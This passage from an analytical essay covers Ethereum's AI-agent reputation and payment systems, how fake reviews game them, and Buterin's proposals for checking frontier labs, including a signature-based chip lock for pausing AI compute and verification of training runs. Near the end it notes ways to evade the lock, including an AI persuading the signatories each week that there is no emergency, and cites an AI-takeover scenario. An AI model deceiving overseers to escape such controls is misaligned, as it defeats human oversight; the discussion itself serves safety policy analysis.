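The most-reviewed agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Capping scores at 100 helps only partly, because a few perfect reviews can still inflate an average. An agent with four reviews averaging 80 needs four perfect scores to reach 90, and the median agent in their data needed only one. On Base that costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents in payments.

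The designers warn in the specification that unfiltered averages are open to attack, and they expect outside services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Singh recommends counting only reviews that come from known clients or include a payment receipt. Xiong and colleagues found payment proofs in at most 0.6% of reviews on any network, so the receipt test would exclude almost all of them. Receipts are also easy to manufacture, because an operator who owns both the buyer and the seller gets the money back, and the facilitator pays the network fee.

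To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues grouped wallets by who first funded them. The test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as apparently coordinated. It probably catches some independent reviewers, since a wallet provider may fund thousands of unrelated customers from one account. But many of the flagged wallets also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which is hard to explain if they were independent.

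Counting how many agents one operator runs is harder, because a platform can register agents for other people. The top 1% of wallets on Ethereum own 58.5% of the agents, and 446 batch transactions created nearly half of them. But one platform, Nookplot, passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes to limit payments according to how much trust honest agents have extended to a seller or its associates. Fake identities would not raise the limit by vouching for one another, but an honest newcomer would also start with nobody to vouch for it.

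### A registered agent on a closed model

Suppose the translator registers correctly, does good work and earns honest reviews, but sends every document to a frontier lab's closed model. The registration file doesn't have to list the model. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer called this a big gap, because agents can behave very differently depending on the model they use. The reply was that validation can cover the model where it matters, and that relying on reputation is fine otherwise.

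None of the proposed validation methods does this well without the lab's help. A validator who redoes the job has to call the same lab and gets whatever model it serves that day. Trusted hardware can show what code the translator ran, but that code only forwards the documents to the lab. A proof of inference would require the lab to commit to the model's parameters and produce the proof. If the lab updates its model, the agent keeps its number and its good reviews, although Singh points out that the reviews now describe the agent as it was before the update. If the lab closes the account, the agent can no longer do its work, though nobody can delete its identity.

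Because the identity doesn't include the model, the translator can switch to an open-weights model without losing its reviews, which is an advantage for people who want less concentrated AI. Similarly, a small company that runs open models could use x402 to sell to strangers before any large platform has accepted it. But this reduces the labs' power only if the open models are good enough to win the work. If they aren't, a successful agent economy would bring the labs more customers. The same is true of zkAPI, which can be used to pay for both closed and open models.

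The payments also depend on companies. Almost all x402 trade uses USDC, whose issuer, Circle, can freeze the tokens at any address. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* attributes most of the volume to three facilitators, and Coinbase runs the main catalogue of services. Anyone may start a competing facilitator, so this is better than relying on a single card network, but it is far from having no intermediaries.

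### Where the money goes

The Foundation has not published a budget for the dAI team or a total for its AI work. Across all its work, it spent about $135 million in 2023, and it held about $970 million at the end of October 2024, roughly four-fifths of it in ether. It reported $32.6 million in grants for the first quarter of 2025. In June 2025 it adopted a policy of spending 15% of its treasury each year and reducing that to 5% over about five years. If the treasury stayed at $970 million, annual spending would fall from about $145 million to under $50 million.

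According to the *Organizational* page of its blog, the Foundation began staking about 70,000 ether in February 2026, which means locking it up to help secure the network in return for a yield. On 23 June it extended its cuts to staff and let 54 people go, about a fifth of its workforce, as it announced in *The EF's new structure* (2026). The analyst Christine Kim (2026) saw this as an effort to save money without changing the Foundation's mission.

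The Foundation had restated that mission in March in a 38-page document, the *EF Mandate*. The *EF Mandate*'s first principle is that users have the final say over their "identities, assets, actions, and agents". It also says that censorship resistance, free and open-source software, privacy and security must stay together, whatever the development priorities. The June reorganisation turned these principles into more practical goals. Users should be able to give an agent limited authority and withdraw it at any time, and every route through an intermediary should have a credible alternative without one. The Foundation wrote the second goal for access to Ethereum. If it applied the same goal to the models that agents use, each closed model would need an open substitute that people could run themselves, and neither ERC-8004 nor zkAPI supplies one.

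In December, after the warnings about elliptic curves, the Foundation put the move to hash-based cryptography ahead of other work. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) had already reported on 25 November that researchers had settled on a hash function that builds on one Ethereum already uses. A week later, *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) described research that will continue beyond 2027. The Foundation has not published how much staff time or money the move will take from the dAI team. But the agent economy needs the change too, because ordinary agent wallets sign their x402 payments with elliptic-curve signatures. Anyone who could forge these signatures could spend an agent's money or steal its identity, including its good reviews.

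Buterin's personal giving is separate, and some of it is much larger. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Shiba Inu tokens that their creators had sent him unasked. They were worth about $665 million on paper, though nobody could have sold so many at once for that price. Balvi, his fund for open-source work against pandemics, started with $100 million that an Indian Covid relief fund returned to him from another Shiba Inu donation. In January 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, for open and secure hardware and software over the following years. This commitment is the most relevant to private AI, because people who run a model at home still have to trust the chip.

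### The question of motive

Ethereum's supporters have an obvious financial reason to want AI agents as customers. Users pay transaction fees in ether and the network destroys part of each fee, so more traffic increases demand for the currency and reduces its supply. The Foundation benefits directly when ether's price rises. If the price had halved in late 2024, the Foundation's treasury would have shrunk by about 40%, as would a budget set at 15% of the treasury. The Defiant's account of the dAI launch also lists rival blockchains with much the same plan, including NEAR, which calls itself "the blockchain for AI". A sceptic could reasonably conclude that blockchain promoters all needed a new story and that AI was the best one available.

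Gerard and Castor (2026) write more bluntly in *The Ethereum Foundation is officially a corporate suicide cult* that "approximately 100% of holders are in it for the money." But they mainly attack the Foundation's ideology, mocking the Mandate as extreme anarcho-capitalism with anime drawings. (A former employee alleges in a lawsuit that the Foundation fired her after she organised a written objection to the Mandate.) Their article therefore supports a charge of greed against the holders much better than one against the people who run the Foundation.

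The Foundation replies that its protocol work "does not exist to make Ethereum more marketable". Some investors evidently believe this and are unhappy about it. DL News' *Ethereum bulls clash over manifesto '180' that reaffirms cypherpunk ideals* reported that some of Ethereum's backers thought the Mandate was at odds with commercial success. Bastian Aue, the Foundation's co-executive director, disagrees. Bankless quoted him as saying that openness, privacy and the other core properties "are what make Ethereum relevant and competitive". If he is right, the Foundation would make much the same decisions whether it had good intentions or wanted a higher price, and outsiders will rarely be able to tell which motive it has.

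So far, fees from AI agents have done very little for ether. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million x402 payments on Base cost about $355,583 in network fees, which the facilitators paid. Holders who hope to profit from the agent economy are mostly betting that customers will come later, or that other investors will expect them to.

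## Can cryptography check the frontier AI companies?

zkAPI lets people question an AI model without giving their names, but the company that runs the model can still spend their payments on training a more dangerous one. Tools that protect users do not stop a frontier lab from training whatever it likes or keeping its strongest model for itself. Restraining a lab requires the power to make it pay for harm, switch off its machines, or deny it sole control of the model. Buterin has made a proposal for each.

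### Making someone pay

Buterin's milder proposal in *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, was legal liability. Coinlive lists three groups who might have to pay for damage: the users of an AI, the deployers who offer it to them as a service, and the developers who build it.

Buterin prefers to place liability on users first, because they decide what the AI does. A user who might have to pay for harm will want a tool that follows her instructions rather than an agent that acts autonomously. He also worries that liability for developers would encourage them to keep their models closed and check every customer's identity. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he accepts liability for deployers and developers too. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give every data centre and biology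 lab a reason to improve its security.

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected bill is only $1 billion, because no court can collect more than the lab has. If the lab caused human extinction, nobody could sue it.

### A lock on the chips

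If he became convinced that liability was too weak, Buterin would want something more "muscular", as Bitcoinist quoted him. This is the soft pause, which would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He sketched a way to build it into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers put a small trusted chip into industrial AI machines, but not into consumer computers.
2. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each sign a permission once a week.
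3. The chip checks the three signatures and lets the machine run for another week.
4. If a signature is missing, the machine stops when the week is over.

Any one of the three bodies can therefore stop the machines by refusing to sign, and all three must agree to restart them. A single body under the influence of a hostile government could thus prolong the pause indefinitely. A body could also stop the machines by accident. If each has a 0.1% chance of missing its signature in any week, the chance of an unintended shutdown within a year is about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures reduces this to less than 0.02%, but then no single body can stop the machines in an emergency. More generally, if the chip requires *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the machines.

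The permission amounts to "all machines may run this week", without naming a particular machine, so a signature that works for one data centre works for every other. The three bodies could still cheat by secretly giving their signatures to a favoured army during a pause. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the chip could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a blockchain, where anyone can copy them. The blockchain serves only to make the signatures public, and other public records could serve much the same purpose. Web browsers already use public logs to catch false website certificates. A blockchain would make it harder, though, for the record's keepers to show the chips one version and the public another.

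The lock would also have the weaknesses of other trusted hardware, since the owner of a data centre can tamper with the chips inside. If its signatures relied on elliptic curves, anyone who could forge them could keep the chips running through a pause. The lock would need hash-based signatures from the start, because replacing a chip is much harder than updating a wallet.

Buterin's numbers are possible but optimistic. To cut computing power by 90%, the locked machines must supply at least 90% of it, and machines sold before the rule have no lock. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new machine has the lock, the locked share reaches 90% after 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6. Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. If they make computing three times as productive each year, then two years after a 90% cut, the remaining machines could do 90% of the original work.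 After a 99% cut they could do only 9%, so the top of his range would be far more effective than the bottom. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than that during a pause, because researchers would have fewer machines for experiments.

### Plan C

Alexander and Buterin disagreed in late 2026 about whether people who fear superintelligence should help to build it. Alexander had written a post called *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Under his definition of SURA, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, safety-minded companies must stop, their worried employees must quit, and countries must restrict AI, whether or not their rivals do the same. Alexander's first choice is "Plan A", a worldwide pause. He calls everything else "Plan C", and by Mowshowitz's summary he expects Plan A to fail and thinks that much of humanity's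 chance lies in Plan C. He opposes SURA because it would leave the race to less careful companies.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) described Plan C more narrowly. In his version, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and concentrate on giving one AI human values. They release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

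Buterin said he had only "medium confidence" in his reply. He judged the plan by a rule he had learned from Alexander's older essays, which is to treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical argument as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for the side that is right. A lead in AI works equally well for whoever has it, and any lab can believe it is the careful one. According to EconoTimes, Buterin expects such labs to see one another's faster development or weaker safeguards as a threat, and to respond by moving faster and becoming more secretive.

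For example, suppose three labs consider themselves careful. The second is one month behind the leader, the third is two months behind, and the nearest careless lab is nine months behind. If the three trust each other enough to pause together, they have nine months to make their AI safe, but if they don't, the leader has only one month.

Alexander accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but replied that such a failure doesn't oblige the better side to surrender (quoted at length in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He compared SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace offered several analogies that seemed better to him. In one, an AI safety company starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than those of a rival already building one.

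An example with invented numbers shows where Alexander and Buterin disagree. Suppose a careful lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins the race, a careless lab has a 30% chance, and careful labs win two times out of three. The total risk is then about 17%. If the careful labs quit, the risk rises to 30%, unless their departure leads to a worldwide pause that reduces it to 5%. Quitting therefore lowers the risk only if the chance of a pause is above 53%. But if the careful labs' presence makes everyone hastier and adds ten percentage points to both risks, the total risk when they stay is 27%, and quitting lowers it if the chance of a pause is above 13%. Alexander's case is strong if racing doesn't make the labs much more reckless, but Buterin thinks it does.

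There are also options between racing and quitting. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed a short trial pause in which one lab stops its frontier training, moves its staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. The lab would lose some of its lead but wouldn't leave the race for good. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander because a company needs a lead before it can accept delays and expensive monitoring. Irving's plan therefore suits a lab that is several months ahead better than one that is a few weeks ahead.

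### Buterin's alternatives to a closed race

Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organisation has a decisive advantage, which is also why he sympathises with open-weight labs, including Chinese ones. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he argues public weights reduce the closed labs' advantage, and doubts that those labs' plans to share their wealth would give foreigners any enforceable claim to it. But open-weight labs would also shorten the nine months that careful companies hoped to spend on safety. Buterin can accept this because he doesn't expect those companies to use the time well.

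He also asked what he would do if he feared superintelligence and open weights more than he does now. The "transparent sandbox" makes most sense as an answer for that case. Several jurisdictions would each hold part of a model's weights, to make it harder for any one organisation to control the complete set.

One way to do this would be to divide the model by layers. A site in Canada could run the first layers and send the intermediate numbers to Japan, which would run the next layers and send its results to Brazil. Generating each token would require all three sites, so any one country could stop the model. If a trip round the three sites took a quarter of a second, a 500-token answer would take about two minutes, which is slow for a chat but acceptable for research.

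Copies are a more serious problem. If one company trained the model before the split, it has had all the weights and can't prove cryptographically that it didn't keep a copy. The countries would have to either post inspectors in the company's data centres or divide the weights from the beginning of training, which means sending far more data between the sites.

### Checking chips and training runs

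A conditional pause like Irving's works only if a lab can tell whether its rivals have stopped. Irving points out that the lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. Better checks would make such pauses easier to agree on, but most are still at the research stage. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) described a strategy in which the think tank RAND recommends that the United States build, among other things, technology for verifying agreements.

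*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent ways for states to check large AI projects. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper also warned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test most of the technology.

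The simplest thing to check about a chip is its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software of this kind. A location check can help catch smugglers, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

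To check a training run, inspectors need a record that the developer can't easily fake. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, while the developer keeps a full record of the training. Inspectors then pick some chips at random, match their snapshots to the record, and repeat parts of the calculation to see whether they get the same result. Even if only one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such chip. The method fails if the developer has a secret data centre, so Shavit also wanted governments to track where chips go after they leave the factory.

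A zero-knowledge proof could replace the repeated calculation and keep the developer's data secret. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024), proving one training step for a network with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger, and training it takes a great many steps, so nobody can currently prove a frontier training run this way.

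The check that labs have begun to accept is much less technical. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess its work from inside the company.

None of these checks needs a blockchain. A lab could use one to publish a dated fingerprint of its model, so that others would notice if it later swapped in a different version, but it could do the same by giving copies of the fingerprint to several governments. A blockchain has an advantage if those governments are hostile to each other and can't agree on who should keep the record.

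### Testing the objections

**Frontier labs can refuse to take part.** A lab that profits from secrecy has little reason to publish proofs or split up its weights. The best answer is to build controls into AI chips, because a lab can't refuse controls that are already inside the machines it buys. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a rule there would reach nearly every Western lab, though it would not bind Chinese factories unless China agreed. The objection is still right that cryptography alone can't make labs take part, because a government would have to require the controls first.

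**Proving what a model computed doesn't show that the model is safe.** A lab could prove every step of a training run that produced a dangerous model. But if an evaluator has tested a model whose fingerprint is published, proofs of inference can stop the lab from secretly selling a different one, though they don't help if the tests miss the danger.

**Computing power stays concentrated even if companies post fingerprints on Ethereum.** Training a frontier model takes so many chips that volunteers with home computers can't compete. Buterin's proposals don't change who owns the chips, but the weekly signatures would change who decides whether they can run. Shareholders and regulators already share control of companies without splitting up the machines. No lab currently needs an outside signature to use its own data centre.

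**Open weights also help attackers.** A developer can't recall a model after publishing it, and anybody can remove its safeguards. Mowshowitz thinks some of AI's new capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Buterin replies that defenders get the published model too, and that if the leading model is closed, they depend on the company that has it. His argument works fairly well for software, but defenders need time to fix the flaws the model finds. If a hospital takes three weeks to install a fix, an attacker who gets the model on the same day as the hospital has three weeks to break in. Giving defenders early access would close much of this gap, but somebody would have to keep the model closed in the meantime. A soft pause would leave consumer computers running, so it wouldn't stop dangerous open models small enough to run on them.

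**A soft pause needs the state power that d/acc's supporters distrust.** Governments would have to require the lock, inspect data centres and punish anyone who removed it. Buterin tried to limit this power. The signatories can stop all the industrial machines or none of them, and they can't read anyone's work. He also thought the nuisance of a weekly signature would discourage governments from extending the lock to home computers. These safeguards are better than a law that lets a minister shut down any data centre she chooses. But they would not stop a powerful state from secretly making unlocked chips for its own army, which would gain a larger lead if everyone else obeyed the pause.

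**Defence may fail against superintelligence.** Buterin disputed this in his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the AI kills most people with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed. He estimated that defenders could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4 to 20. Cleaner air might reduce it by a factor of 4, early detection by another factor of 3, and stronger immunity in the airways by another factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo reposted the response on the forum LessWrong with comments.

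Those three factors multiply to 18. One person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the full set of defences would just about stop it. At the low end of Buterin's range, each patient would still infect three or more people and the outbreak would grow. An AI that designed a disease to escape detection would remove the threefold factor, leaving 6. Buterin's figures are a good argument for clean air against natural diseases, but they don't show that people could survive an enemy who studies their defences first.

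Demski also argues that the strongest AIs would be building the defences. The chip lock has a similar weakness. An AI could keep running through an emergency without forging a signature if it persuaded the three bodies each week that there was no emergency.
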